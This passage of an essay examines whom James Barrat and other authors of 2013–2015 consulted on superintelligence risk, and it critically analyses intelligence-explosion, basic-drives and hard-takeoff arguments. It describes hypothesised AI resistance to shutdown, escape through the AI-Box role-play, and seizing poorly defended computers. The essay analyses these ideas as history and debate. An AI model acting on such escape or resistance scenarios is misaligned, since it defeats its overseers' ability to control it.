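# Who told journalists about superintelligence risk: the sources behind the first popular books, 2013–2015

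## The books, the organisations and the state of AI in 2013

James Barrat, an American documentary filmmaker, published *Our Final Invention: Artificial Intelligence and the End of the Human Era* on 1 October 2013. It was among the first books by a journalist to argue that machines far more intelligent than people could end humanity. Barrat had spent twenty years making films for National Geographic, the BBC, the Discovery Channel and others (Danaylov, 2013, *James Barrat on the Singularity, AI and Our Final Invention*). He was not an AI researcher, and he learned his subject largely by interviewing people who had already thought about it.

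Few people were warning about superintelligence in 2013. Reviewing Barrat's book *Our Final Invention* in Scientific American, the risk researcher Seth Baum wrote that the argument had so far been confined mainly to science fiction and "a small circle of scholars and enthusiasts", and that most AI researchers dismissed the idea of an AI takeover. Baum disclosed his own ties to this circle. He knew Barrat and was an unpaid adviser to a nonprofit that the book discusses heavily. Barrat interviewed many people in the circle, and some of the popular writers who followed him over the next two years drew on the same people. These books were many general readers' first account of the danger.

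### What Barrat argued

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a machine with roughly human ability across many kinds of task. Nobody had built one by 2013; a chess program, for example, could only play chess. Superintelligence means a machine far better than any human at nearly all intellectual work. Barrat calls it artificial superintelligence, or ASI.

In his first chapter, Barrat calls human extinction through AI "not just possible, but likely" unless people begin to prepare for it with great care. He argues that companies and governments are trying to build AGI without adequate safeguards, and that some of the builders expect to succeed within little more than a decade. An AGI could work on its own design, so superintelligence would follow soon after. Whatever its goal, such a machine would seek energy and resources, and it would resist being switched off because it could not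 then achieve that goal. It would care about people only if somebody had made that one of its goals. It could harm them without malice, as farmers destroy the dens of field mice when they plough.

The chapter opens with a story about a machine called the Busy Child, which rewrites its own program and becomes 3 per cent more intelligent each time. Two days after the story begins, it is a thousand times more intelligent than any human. With compound growth of 3 per cent, a thousandfold gain takes about 234 rewrites, or one every twelve minutes for two days. But the 3 per cent figure is invented, and Barrat gives no reason why the gains should hold steady as the easy improvements run out.

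### The other books

Three other popular books from these years discuss superintelligence at some length. Calum Chace, a British writer with a background in business, published *Surviving AI* in 2015. Of the three, it is closest to Barrat's book in how much of it is about superintelligence. Martin Ford, a software entrepreneur, wrote *Rise of the Robots* (2015) mainly about jobs, with a chapter on superintelligence. John Markoff, then a technology reporter at the New York Times, published *Machines of Loving Grace* the same year. Its main subject is the long rivalry between engineers who want to replace people and engineers who want to assist them, so it is more useful as a comparison than as another example of a book like Barrat's *Our Final Invention*.

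Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) outsold and outlasted most of these books, but it belongs with the sources because Bostrom was someone journalists consulted. He is a philosopher who developed many of the arguments himself, and Barrat quoted him in chapter one, a year before *Superintelligence* appeared. A reviewer for Air University Press did group it with Barrat's book and one by the futurist Ray Kurzweil as popular science. Stuart Armstrong, an Oxford researcher, was also a source, and his short book *Smarter Than Us* came out in 2014 from the California nonprofit that Baum advised.

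### Three small organisations

That nonprofit was the Singularity Institute. Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded it in July 2000. The institute later warned about self-improving AI, but its first stated purpose, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, was to create a self-improving AI that would be friendly to people.

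The Singularity Institute never had much money in this period. Karnofsky (2011), a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed its staff that February and noted that it spent about $500,000 a year and took in $500,000 to $700,000. The investor Peter Thiel had supplied $250,000 of that income. An outsider who examined the institute's tax filings and posted the results as *SIAI* (2011) found that Thiel and a few others provided most of the revenue, rather than the broad base of small donors the outsider had expected. In 2007 three people gave a total of $323,000. By the end of 2011 the institute had seven staff, a payroll of about $350,000 and roughly $500,000 in the bank, according to its update, *A brief summary of recent happenings at the Singularity*.

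The Singularity Institute employed only seven people, but it reached a much larger public. From 2006 it ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, where reporters could learn about thinking machines and the future. The institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) reports that the conference drew about 1,000 people and coverage from TIME, NPR and the New York Times.

In his notes, Karnofsky also accepted that a badly designed AI could threaten humanity's existence, but he doubted the institute's team. He told the staff that the people best placed to judge their arguments were "more or less ignoring" them. The staff cited Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who had spent several days looking for a good rebuttal around the San Francisco Bay Area and had not found one. Tallinn became a donor. Ignoring an argument does not refute it, but a few days of asking around is also a weak test of whether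 a refutation exists.

Soon afterwards, the Singularity Institute's director wrote in its *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) that the institute had spent twelve years largely on building a movement and would now turn to research. It had just sold the Summit to Singularity University, a separate organisation, and agreed to give up its name to avoid confusion between the two. On 30 January 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. The new name was deliberately bland because, as MIRI (2013) explained, researchers had told the staff that they could feel awkward working somewhere whose name sounded narrow or "partisan". MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014) reports that funding rose by about 75 per cent in 2013, and its *2014 review* (2015) puts contributions in 2014 at $1,237,557, slightly below the year before. By the time Barrat's book was published, MIRI had given up the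 conference that had made it easy for reporters to find.

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) had the prestige that the Californians lacked. Bostrom founded it at Oxford in 2005 with a small part of a gift of more than £70 million to the university from James Martin, a wealthy writer on computing. Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* repeats a story that the two men sat together at a donors' dinner. Sandberg (2024), *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, is a history by one of the institute's longest-serving researchers and the fullest account of its finances. It puts Martin's funding at £1.3 million for 2006 to 2012, or less than £200,000 a year. In its early years FHI had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom.

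FHI's researchers first worked on the ethics of human enhancement, and they had to write papers on less relevant topics to pay the bills. In 2009 Bostrom started a book on threats to humanity's existence, and the chapter on AI grew until it became *Superintelligence*. FHI held its first conference devoted to AI in January 2011, where participants received an early manuscript. It hired its first two technical researchers on AI safety in 2011 and 2012. So Oxford's research on AI risk was only a few years old when Barrat's book came out, though Sandberg adds that FHI's members had discussed the risk for much longer.

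The third organisation was really a conference series, the AGI conferences, which the AI researcher Ben Goertzel did most to set up. They brought together people who wanted to build general intelligence at a time when most of the field worked on narrow tasks. The organisers called theirs the only major conference series devoted wholly to that aim. Google hosted the fourth meeting at Mountain View, California, in August 2011, and AGI-11's *Announcement* (2011) reports more than 200 registrations, the most up to then. The meeting was still much smaller than NIPS, the leading conference on machine learning, which drew well over a thousand people in those years. The AGI meetings did have academic standards. The 2011 proceedings, *Artificial General Intelligence* (Schmidhuber, Thorisson and Looks, 2011), contain 54 papers, 26 of them short, out of 103 submissions. The participants were also familiar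 with neural networks, and Jürgen Schmidhuber, the first of the three editors, was a pioneer of them.

People moved freely among the three. Goertzel was the Singularity Institute's director of research from 2007 to 2010, and the institute helped to pay for OpenCog, his open-source AGI project. Yudkowsky wrote chapters for a book on global catastrophes that Bostrom co-edited, and Bostrom advised the institute. FHI hosted the AGI conference at Oxford in December 2012. The people who worked for, advised or had close ties to any of these bodies can fairly be called "the circle", though they did not all hold the same views. Goertzel's conferences aimed to speed up the arrival of AGI, while Yudkowsky's institute opposed building it until somebody knew how to make it safe. A journalist could therefore hear real disagreement within the circle, but mostly between people who agreed that AGI was worth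 talking about.

### AI outside the circle

Meanwhile the methods behind today's AI were starting to work. Deep learning means training a neural network, a program with many layers of simple adjustable units, on large amounts of data. An algorithm adjusts the connections between the units, a little at a time, until the outputs improve, so nobody writes the rules that the program follows. The idea was decades old, but in 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, entered such a network in ImageNet, a yearly contest in recognising the objects in photographs. Each program had five guesses per picture. Theirs missed the right answer about 15 per cent of the time, and the next best entry about 26 per cent. Other groups soon switched to the method. *Machine Learning Trends from NIPS 2014* (2014), a machine-learning researcher's post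 for Microsoft, called the progress since 2011 "amazingly rapid".

The dates fall close together:

- Autumn 2012: the Toronto network wins the ImageNet contest.
- 30 January 2013: the Singularity Institute becomes MIRI.
- 1 October 2013: *Our Final Invention* comes out.
- January 2014: Google buys DeepMind, a London company that combines deep learning with learning by trial and error.
- July 2014: Bostrom's *Superintelligence* comes out in Britain, and in September in the United States.

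Barrat's book appeared a year after the ImageNet result, but he probably wrote parts of it before that result. The first chapter puts the world's population at 6.9 billion, and it passed seven billion in late 2011. This is only a hint about timing, since he may have left an old figure in a newer draft. The same chapter names seven organisations whose work might lead to human-level AI: Cycorp, Google, Novamente, Numenta, Self-Aware Systems, Vicarious Systems and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Novamente was Goertzel's small company, and Self-Aware Systems was that of Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who had presented his best-known paper at an AGI conference. The list omits DeepMind, which kept a low profile then, but the circle knew of it because its co-founder Demis Hassabis had spoken at FHI's conference in January 2011.

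### Why the choice of sources matters

Sources give a writer both facts and a way to frame the problem. The sociologist Herbert Gans, who spent long periods in the newsrooms of CBS, NBC, Newsweek and Time, compared reporters and sources to dancing partners in *Deciding What's News* (1979), and concluded that the sources usually lead. Stuart Hall and colleagues made a stronger claim in *Policing the Crisis* (1978), a study of how the British press covered street robbery in the early 1970s. They argued that police, judges and ministers, whom they called "primary definers", spoke first and defined what kind of problem "mugging" was. Critics could object, but they had to start from that definition.

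Hall's primary definers had the authority of the state behind them, and the circle plainly did not. If the circle shaped how journalists described superintelligence, the more likely reason is that almost nobody else had worked out a vocabulary for the subject. Barrat uses that vocabulary in his first chapter, where "AI theorists" predict the machine's "drives", Omohundro's word, and its makers wonder whether it is too late to program in "friendliness", which is Yudkowsky's. A reader who takes the problem in those terms will ask whether the machine can escape and whether its makers can fix its goals in advance, but is much less likely to ask who will own such machines or whose jobs they will take.

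None of this makes the terms wrong. Reporters who cover an epidemic take their vocabulary from epidemiologists, and few people would call that a distortion. It is harder to know whether other people with relevant knowledge, especially those then training neural networks, would have described the danger differently, and whether a journalist in 2012 could have got them to talk about it at all.

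## How Barrat found his interviewees, and who they were

Barrat began to worry about AI before he knew the circle existed. In 2000 he was making a film about Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey*. According to Danaylov, Barrat interviewed three people for it: the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the novelist Arthur C. Clarke, who wrote *2001* with Kubrick. Kurzweil and Brooks struck him as casually optimistic. Kurzweil told him that intelligent machines would not arrive like alien invaders, because people would have made them. Clarke, speaking at his home in Sri Lanka, thought it was only a matter of time before machines dominated mankind. "Intelligence will win out," he said. Science Book a Day reprinted the remark from Barrat's website when it interviewed Barrat in November 2013.

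In a 2017 interview, *A conversation with James Barrat*, Barrat recalled Clarke making a fuller argument, that humans steer the future because they are the cleverest creatures, so cleverer machines would steer it instead. He introduced this as "something like" what Clarke had said, and he had made the same argument in his own voice in 2013. Some of the reasoning may therefore be Barrat's own rather than what Clarke said in 2000. Even so, a science fiction writer seems to have alarmed him first, in the year the Singularity Institute was founded and long before he had heard of it. The circle later gave him arguments for this fear.

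Barrat did not act on the fear for years. He made films about the Gospel of Judas, King Herod's tomb and cave diving, the last of them in 2009. In 2017 he said only that he then interviewed "AI makers" about what could go wrong. His book gives more detail about how he reached some of them.

### From a rumour to Vassar's flat

A friend told Barrat about the AI-Box Experiment, a role-play in which Yudkowsky took the part of an AI locked inside a computer and tried to persuade a human "Gatekeeper" to let him out. The friend's version was a rumour about a lone genius playing against millionaires for millions of dollars. Barrat traced the story to the Singularity Institute's website and found that Yudkowsky had devised the game. He wrote to Yudkowsky, who had a reputation for being reclusive but answered his e-mails. Barrat checked the rumour only with him, and Yudkowsky's account was more modest.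 The bets had been thousands of dollars at most, and the "AI" had won three of the five games. Barrat tells this story in his third chapter, part of which survives as Greater Kashmir's *Looking into the Future*.

Next Barrat invited himself to the San Francisco flat of Michael Vassar, the institute's president. He says he went because he was pleased and amazed that young, intelligent people were devoting their lives to the dangers of AI, and because he hoped Vassar would help him reach the home of Yudkowsky, who kept his address secret.

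Vassar told Barrat that people who came to work at the institute were "the opposite of joiners", and had usually seen the danger before they knew the institute existed. Vassar's own history, as Barrat tells it, doesn't fit this description well. He had degrees in biochemistry and business and had co-founded a company that licensed music to film and television producers. He was thinking of working on the dangers of nanotechnology until 2003, when he met Yudkowsky, whose writing he had read online for years, and came to think AI was the more urgent threat. So the case for alarm that Barrat heard from Yudkowsky and then from Vassar came from one line of thought.

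The visit is hard to date. Barrat calls Vassar the president of MIRI, but Vassar led the institute from 2009 to early 2012 and left before it took that name. The new name was probably added in a late edit. According to a comment under *Upcoming book*, a post on LessWrong, the discussion site that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing, Barrat said the name had changed just in time for the manuscript. The conversation must have taken place before the change, most likely between 2009 and 2011.

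The institute also ran a conference, the Singularity Summit. According to the LessWrong post, Barrat would be at "this year's" meeting, probably the one in October 2012, the last that the institute ran. If so, much of the book must already have been written by then, and the Summit could have added to his list of contacts but hardly started it. The Summit was also the most likely place for him to meet people who disagreed with the institute. Barrat writes that the institute invited speakers who expected no Singularity at all, and some who thought the institute was an apocalyptic cult. Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, spoke there in 2012.

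At the 2011 AGI conference, Barrat and Ben Goertzel polled the participants about when AGI would arrive. Nobody has recorded who introduced the two men, but a reporter who knew Vassar would very likely have met Goertzel. Goertzel held ten posts when Dambrot (2011) interviewed him that June. He ran his own AGI projects and the conference series, and advised the Singularity Institute. He also chaired Humanity+, an association that promotes the use of technology to enhance people, and Vassar sat on its board.

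### What referrals do to a sample

Social scientists call this way of finding people snowball sampling. The researcher asks each contact to name others, then asks those people for more names. It suits groups that appear on no list, such as drug users or, in 2010, people who had thought hard about superintelligence. The statistician Leo Goodman worked out the mathematics in *Snowball Sampling* (1961). His version starts with a random sample of the whole population, whereas Barrat started from a friend's anecdote.

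A little arithmetic shows why the start matters. Suppose that a person inside a circle, when asked whom to talk to next, names another insider with probability *h*, and that an outsider names an insider with probability *q*. With *h* at 0.9, the chance that five referrals in a row stay inside is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59 per cent. A reporter with a deadline may well stop there. Patience helps less than one might expect, because over a long chain the share of insiders settles at

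*q* / (*q* + 1 − *h*).

If outsiders name an insider only one time in twenty, insiders make up 0.05 / 0.15, or a third, of everyone interviewed. That would be far more than the circle's share of AI researchers. These probabilities are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones, but *q*, the chance that an outsider names an insider, was probably well above one in twenty for this subject. If a journalist asked an AI professor about machines taking over the world, the professor would quite naturally have said "try the people in Berkeley".

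This complaint is weaker than it looks, because a journalist doesn't need a representative sample. An AI researcher picked at random in 2010 would probably have had nothing prepared to say about superintelligence, and referrals took Barrat quickly to people who did. The problem arises when a reader or the author treats the agreement of several such people as if each had reached the conclusion alone. An author can address this by starting a second chain of referrals from a contact whom nobody in the first chain supplied.

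### A second start in Blacksburg

I. J. Good, the British statistician who described the intelligence explosion in 1965, had died in 2009 at ninety-two, so Barrat drove to Blacksburg, Virginia, where Good had taught, to talk to his friends. He describes the trip in chapter seven, which the website io9 excerpted. One friend, the statistician Golde Holtzman, showed him Good's old office and took him to the steakhouse where the two men had eaten every Saturday. Holtzman said that three things stirred Good's feelings: the Second World War, the Holocaust and the fate of Alan Turing, his colleague in wartime code-breaking. From this, Barrat draws his own connection between Good's work on early computers, which had helped to defeat Germany, and Good's later hope that a superintelligent machine might rescue humanity again.

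The other friend was Leslie Pendleton, by then a professor and administrator at Virginia Tech, who became Good's assistant in 1980 and looked after his affairs until he died. Barrat asked her whether Good had ever talked about the intelligence explosion. She thought he had changed his mind about it, but she needed time to remember when. On Barrat's last day, she gave him some papers that included a short autobiography Good had written in 1998 for an award ceremony, where nobody read it out. Good had opened his 1965 paper by saying that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, but in the autobiography he suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". Barrat writes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that probably only Pendleton knew the document existed.

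Barrat's account of Good is the most original reporting in the parts of the book that magazines and newspapers excerpted, and it came from Holtzman and Pendleton, who had no connection to the institute, Oxford or the AGI conferences. Barrat had gone to Blacksburg, though, because the people he had been interviewing already treated Good's paragraph as their founding text. Holtzman and Pendleton could tell him what Good had believed and why, but they had no special knowledge of whether Good was right.

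Good had died, so Barrat drew Good's technical views from his papers and from a 1996 interview by David Banks, a former pupil. Good told Banks that he had written the 1965 essay after looking into neural networks, including the Perceptron, which IBM had asked him to evaluate in 1960.

### A census of the main sources

Some of Barrat's quotations come from published work rather than interviews. In his first chapter, *The Busy Child*, he introduces Nick Bostrom with the words "puts it like this", which sounds like a conversation, but the passage comes from Bostrom's 2003 paper on the ethics of advanced AI. Yudkowsky answered Barrat's e-mails, yet some of his best-known lines in the book come from an essay he wrote for Bostrom's volume on global catastrophes. The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge appears in an epigraph taken from a 1993 essay, as Goodreads' *Our Final Invention Quotes*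 shows.

Barrat probably interviewed Steve Omohundro, who was happy to discuss the subject in public, but this is harder to establish. Barrat gives a chapter to Omohundro's theory of drives and quotes from the paper *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*. He also reports what Omohundro "says" and "predicts", but he could have used those verbs after only reading the papers.

Two other researchers, Peter Norvig and Richard Granger, worked well outside the circle. Norvig had run the group responsible for Google's core search algorithms and, according to Google's *Peter Norvig*, had co-written the leading AI textbook. Barrat was interested in him because of Google's intentions, and Norvig denied that the company had a project to build AGI. Granger directed the Brain Engineering Laboratory at Dartmouth College, where he studied brain circuits to turn them into algorithms. He had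 also designed computer systems for military, commercial and medical use, according to Macmillan's *Richard Granger*. Barrat may well have interviewed both men, but a quotation from either would not be enough to establish that he did.

The table lists ten of the main people and shows whether each was inside or outside the circle. The last column shows whether the person had built software that learns from data, by any method.

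| Person | Position | Circle | Contact with Barrat | Subject supplied | Built learning systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Research fellow, Singularity Institute | Inside | E-mail; published work | AI-Box games, Friendly AI | No |
| Michael Vassar | President, Singularity Institute | Inside | Interview at his home | The institute and its purpose | No |
| Steve Omohundro | Founder, Self-Aware Systems | Inside | Published work; interview likely | Basic drives | Yes |
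| Ben Goertzel | Head of Novamente; chair of the AGI conferences | Inside | Direct, including a joint poll | Ways of building AGI | Yes |
| Nick Bostrom | Director, FHI | Inside | Published work | Why superintelligence would not resemble a human mind | No |
| Ray Kurzweil | Inventor; at Google from December 2012 | Inside | Interview in 2000; published work | The optimistic case, accelerating progress | Yes |
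| Peter Norvig | Director of research, Google | Outside | Uncertain | Google's intentions | Yes |
| Richard Granger | Professor, Dartmouth College | Outside | Uncertain | Brain circuits as a model for AI | Yes |
| Golde Holtzman | Statistician, friend of Good | Outside | Interview | Good's life and motives | No |
| Leslie Pendleton | Virginia Tech, Good's former assistant | Outside | Interview | Good's change of mind | No |

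That makes six people inside the circle and four outside. Most of their ties are well documented, but Kurzweil's place inside the circle is doubtful. He was an adviser to the Singularity Institute by 2010, but he was famous long before it existed and had no significant tie to it when Barrat filmed him. If he is counted as an outsider, the split is five and five, and adding Brooks and Clarke makes it five inside and seven outside.

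How Barrat dealt with each source is less certain. He had direct contact with six of the ten: Yudkowsky, Vassar, Goertzel, Kurzweil, Holtzman and Pendleton. Four of those six are insiders. He certainly quoted Bostrom from print, and his contact with the other three is unclear. The ten are not a complete list, since Barrat told Science Book a Day that he had interviewed "a lot of AI researchers". A fuller list could raise or lower the proportion of insiders.

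A headcount also doesn't show what each person contributed. The outsiders in the table supplied a biography, a company's denial and an approach to engineering. The arguments that a superintelligent machine would be dangerous by default came from three insiders, Yudkowsky, Omohundro and Bostrom, and built on Good's paper. The book's sixteen chapter titles, as listed in a library catalogue, have a similar slant. "Four Basic Drives" is Omohundro's subject, "The Law of Accelerating Returns" is Kurzweil's phrase, and "The Singularitarian" and "A Hard Takeoff" are terms used by the institute and its followers.

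The last column shows that half of the six insiders had practical experience with machine learning, though mostly not recent experience with the large neural networks that were about to dominate the field. Kurzweil had made his name with machines that recognised printed letters and speech, Omohundro had done research on machine learning and neural networks in the 1980s and 1990s, and Goertzel's OpenCog combined several learning methods. The other three, Bostrom, Vassar and Yudkowsky, can fairly be described as philosophers who had never made a computer learn anything.

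Reason magazine said that Barrat had talked to "all the significant American players" in the effort to create self-improving AGI, a line the publisher reprints on its page for the book. This is close to true if "players" means only people who said they were working on self-improving AGI. Few Americans described their work that way in 2013, and those who did tended to know Goertzel. This definition excludes university researchers who were working on better speech recognition, for example.

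### The quarrel inside the circle

Barrat also told Science Book a Day that the researchers he had interviewed were "behind" the book. This is hard to believe of Goertzel. Three years earlier, in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), he had attacked the book's central belief.

The "Scary Idea", in his wording, is that making progress towards advanced AGI without a design that is provably safe is highly likely to end the human race. Goertzel said that he had skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had never found the argument set out in full, so he pieced it together himself from four claims:

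1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so a machine with values roughly like ours might soon drift towards something that had no respect for them.
3. Once an AGI reaches a certain level, it is fairly likely to improve itself so fast that nobody can stop it. This is a "hard takeoff".
4. A hard takeoff that starts from anything other than a provably friendly design will probably produce a machine that ignores human rights.

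He granted that the conclusion followed from the premises. He found the first premise reasonably plausible but rejected the second, arguing that human values are probably robust because they have changed constantly through history and come in many forms. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but only after a machine had very obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress up to that point to be fairly gradual. He said he had no strong sense of the odds on the fourth claim.

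Goertzel also doubted that anyone could deliver the proof the institute wanted. A proof about a program holds only under assumptions about the physical world, and physics gets revised. Nobody knows how to turn the everyday notions of "safe" and "friendly" into a precise mathematical goal. GOLEM, the one design of his own that he thought might be provably safe, would need far too much computing power to build. He suspected that any practical, highly intelligent machine would be somewhat unpredictable.

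He proposed that researchers build simple early AGIs, such as artificial toddlers, video game characters and robot maids, study how they behaved, and develop a theory of machine ethics from the results. Humanity could then decide whether to continue, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technologies. He was more afraid of malicious people getting hold of early AGIs than of the AGIs themselves.

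The two sides disagree mainly about the third claim. If machines improve gradually, early systems are the best place to find out what goes wrong, and people who refuse to build them will have nothing to test their theories on. If an early system can get out of control before its makers notice, Goertzel's experiment could cause the accident Yudkowsky warned about. Goertzel admitted that he could not confidently estimate the chance of a hard takeoff. That uncertainty is a fair objection to people who call one likely, but it also weakens his own case for going ahead. He answered that delay also kills, because advanced AI could cure diseases. When a commenter told him that building an AGI without being certain of its safety was like committing the Holocaust, he replied, half joking, that not building one was killing his grandmother.

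Goertzel and the institute both had a stake in the question. He was raising money for an AGI project, and the Scary Idea implied that he should stop. The institute's donors paid it to work on the danger. Neither interest settles who was right. The post shows that the disagreement was serious and had practical consequences, but that the two sides remained on good terms. Goertzel was still one of the institute's advisers when he wrote it, and he praised the Summit for giving its critics a platform.

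He also claimed that most well-informed futurists who had come into close contact with the Scary Idea rejected it, including Kurzweil, Bostrom and the economist Robin Hanson. Bostrom turned out to be a weak example. Four years later, his book *Superintelligence* had a chapter on whether doom was the default outcome, and Goertzel was arguing with him too. In his reply to the book, an essay whose main title is also *Superintelligence*, Goertzel (2015) describes Bostrom as wanting heavy regulation of advanced AI and perhaps its restriction to a few government-approved researchers. The two men had organised a conference together on the effects of AGI at Oxford in 2012.

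Omohundro had built learning systems himself and gave the alarmed side one of its most influential arguments, so the dispute was not simply between builders and theorists. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that even a machine with a harmless goal will behave harmfully unless its makers design it carefully. His position lies between the other two, since he called for careful design but did not demand that work stop until somebody had a proof. Goertzel was one of the three editors of the conference proceedings that included the paper.

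## The ideas the sources supplied: intelligence explosion, basic drives and Friendly AI

Omohundro's account of drives is one of four ideas behind most of the argument in Barrat's book. The oldest is I. J. Good's, that a machine able to design machines would set off runaway growth in intelligence. Yudkowsky argued that nobody knew how to give such a machine a goal that people could live with, and Bostrom warned against imagining it as a kind of person. Barrat combined these ideas and wrote scenes to dramatise them. In several places he states the ideas more definitely than his sources did.

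### Good's argument

In his 1965 paper, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.

The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had joked that building a machine of ordinary human ability would be pointless, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that anyone who could build such a machine could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money.

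In the paper's best-known sentence, Good calls the first such machine the last invention people need ever make. Barrat points out that writers who quote it usually leave off the ending, where Good adds the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". So Good had noticed the control problem in 1965, and he expected the machine to solve it.

The argument is simple, but it isn't a proof, although Barrat calls it a "simple and elegant proof". A machine that can design a slightly better machine will set off an explosion only if the next improvement is not too much harder to find than the last. Good also compares his machine with "any man", but it takes many people to design a computer. A machine that outdid the best engineer alive might still make slower progress than the industry's thousands of engineers, at least until somebody ran thousands of copies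 of it.

### The arithmetic of the Busy Child

Barrat's opening story puts numbers on Good's argument. Its count of 234 rewrites, each a 3 per cent improvement, is slightly too low because the machine starts below human level. If it began at a tenth of human ability, it would need about 312.

The steady 3 per cent matters far more than the starting point. Suppose that each gain is 1 per cent smaller than the one before, so that the machine improves by 3 per cent, then 2.97 per cent, then 2.94 per cent. The gains now add up to a finite total. If the first gain is *g* and each gain shrinks by a fraction *d*, the machine's final level is roughly

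e^(*g*/*d*) = e^(0.03/0.01) = e³, or about 20 times where it started.

If each gain is 1 per cent smaller than the last, the machine is only about fifteen times better by the 234th rewrite, when Barrat's has passed a thousandfold, and it has nearly stopped improving. If each gain is instead 1 per cent larger than the last, the machine reaches a thousandfold after about 122 rewrites, in roughly one day. It never reaches a thousandfold if the gains shrink by more than about 0.43 per cent each time.

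Nobody knows which of these cases is closest to the truth. The sum casts doubt on Barrat's two-day timescale, but a machine that levelled off at twenty times human ability could still be extremely dangerous.

It is also unclear what a thousandfold gain in intelligence would mean. The Busy Child measures itself with IQ tests, but an IQ score shows how a person compares with other people. A score of 140 does not mean twice the intelligence of a score of 70, and no score means a thousand times another person's intelligence.

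Barrat's speed figures are also loose. The Busy Child runs at 36.8 petaflops, or 36.8 million billion calculations a second, which he puts at about twice the speed of a human brain. A few paragraphs later it solves problems "billions, even trillions" of times faster than a person. Almost all of that gain would have to come from better software, since the hardware is only twice as fast. The publisher's excerpt from the same chapter gives the figure as "millions, even billions", which is a thousand times lower, but the scene is otherwise the same. Both versions add that the machine does as much thinking in a minute as the greatest human thinker could do in many lifetimes, but at a million times human speed, a minute equals less than two years of human thought.

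### Hanson, Yudkowsky and the speed of takeoff

Yudkowsky had already argued with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, about how quickly a machine could become superintelligent. They debated in long series of blog posts in late 2008 and in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011, according to LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom" was their word for a machine's sudden leap to superintelligence.

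According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected AI to develop gradually, as farming and industry had, with many people improving many technologies over decades or longer. He opened the debate with an imaginary company, UberTool, which makes tools that help improve one another. UberTool keeps its best tools to itself, uses them to make better ones, and plans to emerge only when it can dominate most of the world's industries. Hanson asked what it would take to persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

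Hanson's real example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team had a working system, and he demonstrated its mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in San Francisco. This looked like an ideal case of tools improving tools, yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are seldom enough, because most useful tools also need thousands of small ones, which accumulate among a large community of builders and users. He saw no reason why a small group of AIs would be an exception. The exchange appears in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

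Yudkowsky thought that Engelbart had failed because the loop was incomplete. Better tools helped the team, but the people using them had the same brains as before. An AI that rewrote its own methods of thinking would be improving the thing that did the improving. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Hard Takeoff*, compares this to interest on a bond. If an investor spends the interest, wealth grows in a straight line, *y* = *mt*. If the investor buys more bonds with it, the rate of growth depends on how much there already is:

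d*y*/d*t* = *my*, which gives *y* = e^(*mt*).

He did not think self-improvement would follow this smooth curve either. He argued that when a system uses its output to improve itself, either each improvement leads to too little further improvement and the process stops, or the process accelerates extremely quickly. A machine would pass through human level at a pace people could follow only if returns diminished at exactly the right rate.

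He gave several reasons to expect jumps along the way. Human brains are built much like chimpanzee brains, only larger, yet only humans have a civilisation, which weakly suggests that a small change in design can have enormous effects. A machine improving slowly on a thousand processors might take over poorly defended computers across the internet, or rent more processors. And an AI that understood AI research well enough to rewrite the field's leading textbook, which Norvig had co-written, could begin to do the research itself.

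The arithmetic of the Busy Child supports Yudkowsky on one point, since a change of 1 per cent in either direction produces a very different result, but it does not show that takeoff would be fast. As a reader commented under his post, *m* in the equation can take any value. A machine that gained 3 per cent a year would follow the same curve as the Busy Child but take 234 years to achieve a thousandfold gain. To show that takeoff is fast, one must show that *m* is large, and the chimpanzees and the spare computers are only suggestive evidence of that.

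Yudkowsky wrote that he did not believe anyone could predict the course of a hard takeoff mathematically, and he forecast only that one would happen. Barrat's two days and 3 per cent are therefore more exact than Yudkowsky's forecast in that post. One of the larger numbers may have come from him, though. He noted that processors ran at two billion cycles a second while neurons fire about a hundred times a second, a ratio of twenty million to one. He was comparing the speed of single steps, but the brain takes billions of steps at once.

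A stock market speculator who reviewed Barrat's book on the Bayesian Investor Blog in February 2014 called a takeoff within hours its weakest claim. He wrote that a large fraction of the people who had worked on AGI thought it too improbable to deserve much attention. His example was Eric Baum, who wrote *What Is Thought?* (not the reviewer Seth Baum). He complained that Barrat gave such people no reason to reconsider. Speed matters because a machine that improves within hours can act before anyone reacts, while one that takes years will have rivals and watchful owners. The reviewer wanted Barrat to consider the slower case and to address readers who put the chance of the first AGI conquering the world at 1 per cent.

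Barrat's opening scene depends on a fast takeoff, but he could have heard the case against one within the circle, whose members disagreed about it in public. Hanson was a research associate of Bostrom's institute at Oxford, MIRI published the debate as a book, and Goertzel also expected slow progress up to human level.

### The replicators

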